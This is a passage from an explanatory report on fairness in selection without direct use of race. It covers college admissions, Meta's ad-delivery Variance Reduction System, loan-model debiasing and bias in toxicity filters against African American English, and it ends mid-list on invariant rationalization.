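| −0.50 | 98% | 1.64 | Reject |
| 0.18 | 83% | 2.00 | Admit |
| 1.00 | 26% | 1.57 | Reject |
| 2.00 | 1% | 2.03 | Admit |

An applicant who scores 1.00 does worse than one who scores 0.18 because the higher score makes the applicant look white. Ray and Sethi compare this policy with three others:

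| Policy | Who gets in | Black share of class | Mean score, all | Mean, Black students | Mean, white students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | Above 1.76 | 1% | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Aware | Black applicants above 0.81, white applicants above 1.90 | 20% | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Blind, highest average score | 0.07 to 0.30, and above 1.94 | 20% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Blind, higher scores never hurt | Above 2.13, plus 14% of those from −0.92 to 2.13 | 20% | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

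Meeting the target lowers the average score by 0.13 points if the college can see race and by 0.39 points if it can't. The gap between the average white student and the average Black student grows from 1.21 points to 2.05, which is wider than the 1.6-point gap among applicants. The aware policy admits the top eighth of Black applicants. The blind policy admits about as many, but roughly 98% of them come from the low band, where most applicants are Black. It rejects nearly all the Black applicants the aware policy admits. The policy in the last row produces almost as wide a gap because it admits a few people from a very broad range of scores.

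Colleges often say they seek a diverse class because diversity breaks down stereotypes, but Ray and Sethi point out that the wider gap in scores between Black and white classmates could reinforce them.

No college could announce a policy like this, since applicants just above the low band would deliberately answer a few questions wrong. Ray and Sethi suggest that a college could get a similar result by recruiting from two separate pools, elite high schools and largely segregated schools with lower scores. Their example is also extreme, because the groups' averages are more than two standard deviations apart, while Fryer and colleagues found a gap in SAT scores of a little over one. The theorem does not depend on the size of the gap.

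### Neighborhood preferences in Chicago

Chicago's selective public high schools used racial quotas until 2009. Since 2010 they have given preference by neighborhood, sorting the city's census tracts into four tiers by measures such as family income, adult education and home ownership. *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action* (Ellison and Pathak, 2021) studies applications for 2013–14, when each school filled 30% of its seats with the highest scorers citywide and divided the rest equally among the tiers. The score combines grades, a state test and an entrance exam on a 100-point scale.

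The tiers are compared with a simulated policy that gives bonus points to Black and Hispanic applicants and to applicants from low-income families. The bonuses are set so that Payton and Northside, the two most selective schools, would each have the same shares of minority and low-income students as under the tiers.

| School and policy | Mean score | Lowest score admitted | Gap between majority and minority students |
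|---|---|---|---|
| Payton, bonuses | 98.8 | 94.6 | 1.8 |
| Payton, tiers | 98.0 | 89.0 | 3.2 |
| Northside, bonuses | 98.7 | 94.2 | 1.8 |
| Northside, tiers | 97.7 | 87.3 | 3.8 |

These small differences matter because results on college-level Advanced Placement exams rise steeply near the top of the scale. Ellison and Pathak measure a policy's efficiency by how much it widens the spread of scores within a school. The bonuses achieve the same diversity as the tiers while widening the spread only 28% as much at Payton and 22% as much at Northside.

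The tiers widen the racial gap because they exclude high-scoring minority students from better-off neighborhoods. They also let in some lower-scoring white and Asian students from poor neighborhoods, which narrows the gap, but by less. Ellison and Pathak (2016) give a deliberately extreme example in an earlier version of the study. Payton rejected a Black applicant with perfect grades, a perfect entrance exam and an overall score of 98.8, and admitted a Black applicant from a poorer tract who scored 89.3.

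Part of the inefficiency comes from the design of Chicago's plan. Ellison and Pathak found that reweighting the neighborhood measures and using each student's own eligibility for subsidized school lunches would raise efficiency to 44% at Payton and 39% at Northside. More elaborate formulas built with machine learning added little. They conclude that most of the remaining inefficiency comes from the ban on using race. Unlike the theoretical models, Chicago's plan has no racial target, because the city designed the tiers to mix students by social and economic background.

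### UCLA's change of policy in 2006

California's ban on racial preferences first applied to the class that entered the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1998. In 2006, protesters objected to how few Black students UCLA enrolled. The chancellor asked the admissions committee to switch quickly to a "holistic" process, in which readers judge the whole application. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) compares decisions before and after the change.

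The new process put less weight on test scores and favored applicants whose grades, scores and family background made them more likely to be Black. It also increased the advantage that Black applicants had over others with similar records, so it was not truly blind to race. Black applicants gained as a group, but among those with high test scores whose parents had not gone past high school, the admission rate fell from 74% to 53%. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 65 such applicants before the change and 77 after it. Admission rates also fell for similar applicants in every other group.

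Zitzewitz estimates that, judged by UCLA's earlier preferences, this approach worsened the admitted class four to five times as much as simply moving places from one group to another would have. That comparison assumes the earlier preferences were correct. If UCLA had come to believe that it had been relying too much on test scores, part of the change was an improvement by its new standards.

Zitzewitz also simulated a strictly blind policy that would admit the same number of Black students. It lowered the average SAT score by 144 points, on the 2400-point scale then in use, compared with a policy that ignored race and had no target. Open racial preferences lowered the average by 8 points. The ratio of these two losses, more than 15, is far above the factor of three in Fryer and colleagues' work, mainly because the simulation could not use zip codes, which Zitzewitz expects courts would reject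 as too close a proxy for race. The ratio is sensitive to the assumptions and falls to between 6 and 12 when adjusted for how likely each admitted applicant is to enroll.

A court's test for discrimination could lead colleges to reward proxies for race. Suppose the court requires that race have no effect on admission in a regression that controls for grades, scores and family background. Zitzewitz shows that the number of minority students a college admits must then equal the sum of all admitted students' estimated probabilities of belonging to a minority. The college can admit more minority students and still pass the test only by admitting more people who look like minority applicants on paper.

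### Low income as a goal in itself

A college may prefer applicants from poor neighborhoods or families for their own sake, rather than as a stand-in for race, for instance because they have overcome more to reach the same score or would gain more from a degree. Low income is then part of the college's definition of merit, and a middle-class Black applicant who loses a place to a poorer one because of this preference has not suffered a proxy penalty.

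Ellison and Pathak address this reply by including low-income students in their measure of diversity. The bonuses in their comparison bring in as many low-income students as Chicago's tiers do, so valuing those students does not justify the tiers' larger reduction in scores. The tiers also admit fewer low-income students than a racial quota with a similar effect on scores would, partly because a family's neighborhood is only a rough guide to its income.

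A school system that values both economic and racial diversity does best by considering both income and race. If Payton gave bonus points only for low income, its students could be 43% low-income and 37% minority, with an average score of 98.0. If it also gave bonus points for minority status, they could be 40% low-income and 48% minority, with the same average score.

When the pressure on a university changes, its response can help show whether it values a trait for its own sake or as a stand-in for another. Before 2006, UCLA gave a sizable advantage to applicants with low family income and less educated parents. Zitzewitz estimates that the new admissions process cut this advantage by about two-thirds. A university that valued disadvantage for its own sake would have had no obvious reason to make that cut in response to protests about race. But the new process changed many things at once,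 so the cut is only suggestive evidence of what the university wanted.

### US law since 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a college may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if the college credits the individual for a quality such as courage or determination. But colleges may not use essays or other means to recreate the system the Court struck down.

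Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, finds that after the decision, Black students' share of enrollment fell at more selective colleges and white students' share rose. The share of students with Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, also fell. This fits Chan and Eyster's prediction that a ban reduces diversity even when colleges are free to seek it in other ways.

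The majority opinion did not decide whether a college may choose a race-neutral criterion because it expects the criterion to change the racial makeup of the class. Federal appeals courts have allowed selective high schools some room to do so. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit upheld a Virginia school's policy of reserving places for top students from every middle school. In *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. School Committee for the City of Boston* (2023), the First Circuit upheld a plan that distributed places by zip code. The Supreme Court declined to review the Virginia case in February 2024 and the Boston case that December, with Justices Alito and Thomas dissenting both times. These denials set no precedent, so the question remained open.

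The Justice Department takes a stricter view. In a memorandum of July 29, 2025, *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination*, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that a neutral criterion becomes an unlawful proxy when an institution selects it because it correlates with race, or uses it to favor a racial group. Her examples include recruiting in places chosen for their racial makeup and some requirements that applicants describe their "lived experience" or the obstacles they have overcome. The memorandum recommends criteria such as academic merit or financial hardship, applied without demographic goals. On this view, a college may prefer low-income applicants in order to help poor students, but not in order to raise its Black enrollment. The memorandum does not bind the courts.

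In February 2025 the Education Department told colleges in a letter that dropping standardized tests to increase racial diversity would be illegal. A federal judge in Maryland struck the letter down that August, in *American Federation of Teachers v. Department of Education*, because the department had not followed the required procedures. The ruling did not settle whether using such proxies for race is legal, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026.

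In August 2025, President Trump also directed the Education Department to collect more detailed admissions data from colleges. With applicants' race, grades and test scores, officials could run the kind of regression test that Zitzewitz describes. A college that kept a diversity target would then have a stronger reason to favor applicants whose applications resemble those of minority students. But the July memorandum treats choosing criteria for that purpose as discrimination.

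## Housing ads and loans balanced without seeing race

Employers and colleges choose among people who have applied, but a social media platform helps decide who hears about an opportunity. A landlord may ask Facebook to show an apartment ad to everyone in a city. Facebook then picks which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will click. If the predictions differ by race or sex, the audience can be unbalanced in the same way, even though the landlord excluded nobody.

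Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in 2022 to reduce such imbalances in housing ads. It built the Variance Reduction System, which operates nationwide and adjusts each ad's audience to meet an outcome target without using any individual user's recorded race or gender.

### The 2022 settlement

The US government sued Meta on June 21, 2022, under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, describes the suit as the government's first case about algorithmic bias under that law. The government objected that Meta let advertisers include or exclude users by protected traits, used those traits to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and used them to help choose which eligible users would see an ad.

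The two sides settled at once. Meta paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty then available under the act, according to the Justice Department's summary. It also stopped using its lookalike tool for housing ads and promised to build the new system. The settlement contains no finding that Meta was liable. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

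### Measuring an ad's imbalance

The settlement target compares who could see an ad with who does. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the calculation. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An *impression* is one showing of an ad. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received from any advertiser in those 30 days, and its *delivery ratio* is its share of this ad's impressions. The *variance* is half the sum of the gaps:

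variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

This is different from the usual statistical variance. It is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two sets of ratios match. Suppose an ad has these figures:

| Estimated race | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 14% | 6 |
| White | 50% | 64% | 14 |
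| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 28 points, and the variance is half that, 14%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, 140 of those that went to white users would have to go to Black users (80) and Hispanic users (60) instead.

The target is based on ad impressions rather than people, so people who see more ads count more. If 100 women and 100 men are eligible, and each woman has seen 300 ads and each man has seen 200, the women's eligible ratio is 60%.

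Individual ads may miss the target. The settlement instead sets the percentage of housing ads that must have low variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May through August 2024. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, they were:

| Variance | Ads required to meet it | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
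| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. It tested Meta's method on artificial data and recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads of its own, so it had little way to check those totals.

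### Estimating race from surname and zip code

Users can tell Meta their gender, but Meta's user database doesn't record their race. To measure variance by race, Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places. For each race, BISG multiplies the share of people with the user's surname who are of that race by the share of that race's population who live in the user's zip code. It then scales the results to add up to 100%.

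Suppose 40% of people with a user's surname are Black and 60% are white. The user's zip code is home to 2 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching zip code rate gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the user is Black is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Meta applies a 50% threshold, so it would count this user as Black.

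A Black user whose surname and address are both more typical of white people would count as white. An ad can therefore meet the target for estimated race but miss it for actual race, just as a firm that hires equally from long-haired and short-haired applicants may not hire equal numbers of women and men. Using artificial data, Guidehouse found that the measured variance changed with the threshold, though it considered 50% a reasonable and standard choice.

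Meta also adds random noise to the group totals. This technique, called *differential privacy*, makes it hard to work out one user's race from a change in a total.

### How the controller decides whose bid to raise

Engineers at Meta describe the part of the system that makes the adjustments, called the *controller*, in a technical paper: Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. It works as follows:

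1. A user scrolls to a place where an ad can appear. The ads that could fill it enter an auction, in which each ad's total combines the value of the impression to the advertiser with a measure of the user's experience. The highest total wins.
2. For each housing ad in the auction, the controller receives two inputs. One is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarizes the user's activity on the platform. The other is the sign of the ad's current imbalance, which indicates whether women, for example, have received less or more than their eligible share so far. The size of the imbalance is left out.
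3. One controller handles gender and another handles race. Each votes either to raise the advertiser's bid or to leave it alone, and the bid rises only if both vote to raise it.
4. The system raises a bid by multiplying it by a fixed number, large enough to have put a housing ad at the top of the auction about 40% of the time in past data. In a stronger version, the system also lowers every bid that it does not raise, by enough to put the ad at the bottom about 85% of the time.
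5. After a set number of impressions, the system updates the noisy group totals and the sign of the imbalance.

A separate model produces the embeddings. Meta trained it to predict which ads people click and left out any input that states a protected trait or derives from one.

The controller has to learn which embeddings call for a higher bid, although its training data do not label users as women or men. Its only feedback is a reward for each batch of impressions, equal to the number that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved groups, plus or minus some noise. If women are underserved and men are overserved, a batch with 60 impressions to women and 40 to men earns a reward of 60 − 40 = 20, before noise.

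A neural network gives every user in the batch a score, and training adjusts the network until the scores in each batch add up to roughly the reward. Comparing batches then reveals what kind of user earns points. Suppose there are only two patterns of activity, A and B. A batch with 70 A users and 30 B users earns a reward of 30, and a batch with 30 A users and 70 B users earns −10. The scores a and b must satisfy

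70a + 30b = 30

30a + 70b = −10

The solution is a = 0.6 and b = −0.4. Each score is the probability that the user is a woman minus the probability that the user is a man, so these scores correspond to 80% of A users and 30% of B users being women. The group totals alone were enough to recover both percentages.

With enough data, the controller's gender score therefore approaches an estimate of the user's gender. When women are underserved, the score counts toward raising the bid for users who are more likely than not to be women. Meta's controller uses only the sign of the score, so it counts the same for a user who is 51% likely to be a woman as for one who is 99% likely. The best blind hiring rule also contains a gender classifier, but it uses the probability itself and weighs it against the applicant's merit.

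### What the design means for individual users

In this example, 30% of B users are women. When an ad has reached too few women, the system gives these women no boost, and the stronger version lowers their chance of seeing the ad. The 20% of A users who are men become more likely to see it. The correction is meant to help women, but it imposes a proxy penalty on women with pattern B. This design can't avoid some such penalty unless the embedding identifies gender perfectly.

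Whether pattern B hurts or helps a woman depends on the ad. If an ad has reached too few men, women with pattern B benefit from looking like men. In hiring, the penalty for short hair always went the same way. A woman with pattern B would consistently lose opportunities only if ads of one kind kept reaching too few women.

The size of the penalty is unknown. No outside researcher has shown which traits or activities the embedding relies on, or how many members of underserved groups become less likely to see an ad. Imana and colleagues note that few details about the controller are public and that Meta does not tell advertisers how the system changes their bids.

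Balancing race and gender separately can also leave out a group defined by both, such as Black women. Suppose Black and white users should each receive half of an ad's impressions, as should women and men. If white women receive 50 impressions and Black men receive 50, the variance is zero for both race and gender, but no Black woman has seen the ad. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) criticizes the system for not protecting against this kind of discrimination.

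### The 2025 audit

In Meta's two-week experiment, the stronger version of the system reduced the share of housing ads with variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. A version that could only raise bids reduced that share by 54% for gender and 30% for race.

Imana and colleagues tested the system using only the tools available to ordinary advertisers. They ran the same ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once not. Because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, they used six other ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. They tested each ad on three audiences for race and three for gender, which made 36 pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

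The auditors built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and gender. Because Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, the auditors arranged each audience so they could infer race from location.

| Variance in the 18 pairs for each attribute | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Race, above 10% | 18 | 0 |
| Race, at most 5% | 0 | 15 |
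| Gender, below 5% | 15 | Not the main source of change |

The system had little gender imbalance to correct, but it clearly changed the racial mix. For example, Black users received about 60–65% of the hair product ad's impressions without the system and 43–44% with it.

The audit is weaker evidence that the system meets Meta's exact target. The auditors could not see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to an estimate based on their own average. Still, six very different ads reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which would be unlikely if the system did nothing.

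The voluntary extension to jobs and credit performed much worse in a smaller test. When the auditors declared the hair product ad to be an employment or credit ad, Black users still received 55–60% of its impressions, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied looser standards where it had no binding target.

### Fewer people reached at a higher cost

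*Reach* is the number of different people who see an ad. Across the 36 pairs, turning the system on lowered average reach by 9.82% and raised advertisers' average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%.

The settlement allows this because it sets a target only for the ratio between groups. If an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, a platform could equalize the numbers by showing it to 200 more men or to 200 fewer women. The second approach is called *leveling down*, since nobody gains. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the auditors found that both of the groups they compared lost reach. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

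Counting impressions also makes it possible to meet the target by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the ad's variance is zero.

Small ads also count as much toward the target as large ones, which creates another loophole. The auditors examined about 33,000 political ads and assumed that housing ads have a similar distribution of budgets. The settlement's 10% target for race would let Meta exempt the largest 19% of such ads, which would leave almost 79% of all impressions uncorrected. The auditors did not find that Meta had done this.

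### Splitting the budget between groups

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, aimed at white women, white men, Black women and Black men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 tests. In the great majority of tests, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men, and cost less per person.

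*Budget splitting* is an aware rule, like separate admission cutoffs for women and men. A woman whose activity resembles that of most men is in the women's campaign, so she competes for an impression only with other women. She may still miss the ad if Meta predicts she is unlikely to click, but she doesn't lose a boost by being misclassified as a man.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from using group membership, because the two methods also bid differently. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. The auditors present budget splitting as proof that a better trade-off is possible rather than as a finished solution.

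It would also be hard to use for real housing ads. The auditors knew people's race from voter records, which most advertisers don't have, and the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by protected traits. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using its existing estimates of race. But a Black user whom BISG classifies as white would then be in the wrong campaign, so part of the proxy problem would return.

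### After court oversight

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026. *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl* (2023), which the parties sent to the judge, gives the same end date for the settlement. After that date, the settlement no longer required Meta to meet the targets or submit to outside review.

Meta still treated housing ads as a special category that August. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' online policies, recorded an August 10 version of Meta's help page with advice on fixing rejected housing ads. Declaring an ad as housing used to turn on the Variance Reduction System, but the help page does not show whether the system was still running or how well it performed.

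### Searching for a less discriminatory loan model

Lenders also have to judge group outcomes without knowing applicants' race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits, but its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally bars them from asking about race for most loans other than mortgages. To compare approval rates across racial groups, they often estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Meta does.

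Lenders had a reason to search for a *less discriminatory model* because a plaintiff in a disparate-impact case can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that works equally well. A lender can train many versions with different variables or settings, discard those that predict repayment poorly, and choose the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval rates. The search can succeed because different models often predict repayment about equally well.

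The gap in approval rates can hide what happens to individual applicants. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and the lender has 1,000 loans to give:

| Model | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Group 2 rate as a share of group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 400 | 67% |
| Alternative | 560 | 440 | 79% |

Group 2 gains 40 loans overall, but the alternative model might approve 90 group members whom the original rejected and reject 50 whom the original approved. To find those 50, the lender has to compare the two models' decisions for each applicant.

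Whether those losses are unfair depends on how the alternative model closes the gap. It may drop a variable that had been holding back good borrowers. Massachusetts, for example, accused the student lender Earnest of using a model that harmed Black and Hispanic applicants by counting the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. Removing that variable would help a reliable borrower from a college with many defaults. The alternative model may instead add weight to a trait because it is common in group 2. That creates a proxy bonus, and members of group 2 without the trait can lose out.

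### Adversarial debiasing

One way to produce a less discriminatory model is *adversarial debiasing*, one of the methods that Goethals and colleagues tested. In lending, the first model predicts repayment, and a second, the *adversary*, tries to guess the applicant's group from that prediction. Training adjusts the first model to minimize

prediction error − α × adversary's error

The developer chooses α, which sets how much accuracy the first model can lose to make the adversary fail. The adversary keeps learning, so the first model can't succeed by exploiting one fixed weakness. If the best possible adversary does no better with the scores than without them, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and any single cutoff gives both groups the same approval rate.

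This objective doesn't restrict how the first model hides the group. Suppose group 1 has higher incomes on average, 30% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 rent their homes, and renting doesn't help predict repayment once income is known. Scores based on income alone help the adversary guess the group. Adding points for renting raises group 2's average score more than group 1's, which makes the guess harder. A homeowner in group 2 can then rank below a renter in the same group who has a lower income and is less likely to repay.

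Under the conditions of Divol and Gaucher's theorem, no blind algorithm that fully equalizes the scores can avoid upsetting the within-group order.

In Goethals and colleagues' test on census records, adversarial debiasing changed the order in which women were ranked, but the new ranking was slightly more accurate, so reordering is not always harmful in practice. The records cover income rather than repayment, so we can't tell from them how many loan applicants would gain or lose.

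### The 2026 credit rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Lenders remain liable for disparate treatment, including when they intentionally use proxies for a protected trait.

The change weakens lenders' legal reason to search for less discriminatory models and makes some results of a search riskier to use. A lender has a business reason to drop a variable that adds little to the prediction of repayment, but a lender that rewards renting because renters more often belong to group 2 has deliberately chosen a proxy. Adversarial debiasing is harder to classify. No employee selects renting as a stand-in for race, but renting gains weight only because the developer trained the model to make the groups' scores alike.

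The bureau changed its regulation but could not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the rule leaves in place. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act allows disparate-impact claims.

States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle the case over its lending practices. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that spell out disparate-impact liability under its civil rights law, including for lenders. A nationwide lender may therefore still need to look for less discriminatory models in some states, while making sure the one it picks does not rely on an intended proxy for race.

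## Toxicity filters corrected for bias against dialects and identity groups

A *toxicity filter* estimates how likely a comment is to be abusive, and the platform may then remove the comment, hide it or send it to a human reviewer. Unlike Meta's ad controller, which uses a record of what each user does on the platform, the filter usually has only the text. It lacks the facts that often decide whether the words are an attack, such as who wrote them, who will read them and whether the writer and reader are friends.

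By the late 2010s, researchers had found filters that treated the word "gay" and features of the dialect African American English (AAE) as signs of abuse. AAE is common among Black Americans, although many do not use it and some other people do. Later corrections aimed to flag less of these groups' harmless speech without giving the filter any more information about the speaker. A filter corrected this way might let abuse through because it is written in AAE, or keep flagging Black users who do not write in the dialect.

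### What the text leaves out

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured how much the missing facts matter. They chose 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, against Black people (the n-word), gay people (the f-word) or women (the b-word). Some members of each group have *reclaimed* the slur and use it among themselves to express pride or friendship. For each slur, six to nine members of the relevant community judged twice whether a moderation model should report a post as hate speech, once assuming that the author belonged to the community and once assuming otherwise.

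The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used filter from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. For the n-word, the filter's score differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by an average of 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. The filter scored these posts roughly as if outsiders had written all of them. For the f-word, the two gaps were almost equal, and for the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to the annotators' answers if the author was an insider.

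Knowing the author's identity would not settle every case. The annotators' agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also tended to judge derogatory posts the same way whoever the author was. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through networks of people who work in AI, but the low agreement shows that even a rule that took the author's identity into account would have no single correct answer to match.

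### How identity words and dialect became signs of abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a filter that gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man." It was trained on about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (9.6% × 3% ÷ 0.5%). The training data had too few harmless uses of the word for the filter to learn when it was an insult.

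The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly. They tested the filter on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting different identity words into the same templates. The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless text that a filter flags, varied 29% less from one identity word to another than before. The rate of missed abuse varied 16% less, and accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

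Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay have more of their comments removed. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those people's comments appear sooner.

The labels were biased against AAE. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled with no information about who wrote them. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a word-based detector, then trained a filter on each collection.

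| Training data | Label | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Harmless white-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

"Harmless" here means only that the crowdworkers had not given the tweet that label. The filters also missed harmful tweets more often when they were in white-aligned English. The second filter passed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that crowdworkers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

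Sap and colleagues then ran the first filter on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, it gave tweets by Black authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. The gap between dialects was wider, at 38.7% compared with 18.5%. This would be expected if the filter reacted to dialect and only some Black authors used the dialect it rated as more offensive.

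Sap and colleagues assumed that AAE tweets do not contain more abuse than other tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) partly tests this assumption. Filters trained on each of five datasets flagged AAE tweets more often, and the gap usually narrowed but did not disappear when the tweets shared the same keywords.

In a further experiment, Sap and colleagues traced part of the problem to the information crowdworkers were given. Separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets. Workers told nothing about the author judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures are not necessarily correct.

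So far the filters have had no fairness target. They learned a bias from their training data, as the hiring model did from managers who underrated women.

### Hiding dialect from the filter

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial debiasing, the technique that can also even out loan scores. Their filter has an encoder, which turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which predicts abuse from those numbers. The adversary tries to detect AAE from the same numbers, and the filter learns to minimize

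α × (classifier's error) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%)

Xia and colleagues set α at 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding dialect, and chose the version of the model with the lowest false-positive rate on a validation set.

| Training data | AAE tweets tested | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | From the same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
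| 100,000 tweets | 20,000 others, assumed harmless | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | From the same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 25,000 tweets | 20,000 others, assumed harmless | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Xia and colleagues attribute the failure on the smaller collection to its test set. Crowdworkers had labeled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to test on. A shortage of test tweets can't explain the last row, where the test set had 20,000 tweets and the rate still did not fall. A more likely reason is that when nearly every AAE tweet in the training data is labeled toxic, a filter can hardly learn to predict the labels without also learning to detect the dialect.

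Even in the successful case, the encoder hid dialect only partly. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, and when training continued, the filter became much worse at detecting abuse.

### Filtering and relabeling the training data

Developers can also use *data filtering*, which keeps only some of the training tweets, chosen by how easy each one is for a model to learn. The idea is that a model can often get easy examples right from a superficial clue, such as a swear word. Zhou and coauthors tested several versions in 2021, and Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) reproduce their figures in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*. The full training set gave a false-positive rate of 16.8% on AAE tweets. Training on the hardest third lowered it to 13.7%, while training on the easiest third raised it to 19.5%. A random third gave 16.7%,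 so the choice of examples caused the change. Even the filter trained on the hardest third still flagged 62% of harmless swearing.

Zhou and coauthors found that correcting the labels of AAE tweets worked better than debiasing the model. Chuang and colleagues also report that relabeling reduced false positives on AAE more than their own method did. This fits Sap and colleagues' experiment. If crowdworkers mislabel a dialect because they don't recognize it, better labels remove the cause of the model's bias.

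Xia and colleagues call relabeling slow and expensive. Annotators who are told a tweet's dialect are also using a proxy for the author's race, and might excuse a real insult because of it. The finished filter still has no information about the speaker, so when the same words are friendly from one person and hostile from another, it can learn from correct labels only which meaning is more common.

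### The game behind invariant rationalization

Chuang and colleagues tried to make the filter ignore words whose link to abuse varies from one group of tweets to another. They adapted *invariant rationalization*, which trains three models together:

1. A *generator* selects some of the words in a tweet and masks the rest.
2. One predictor estimates from the selected words whether the tweet is toxic.
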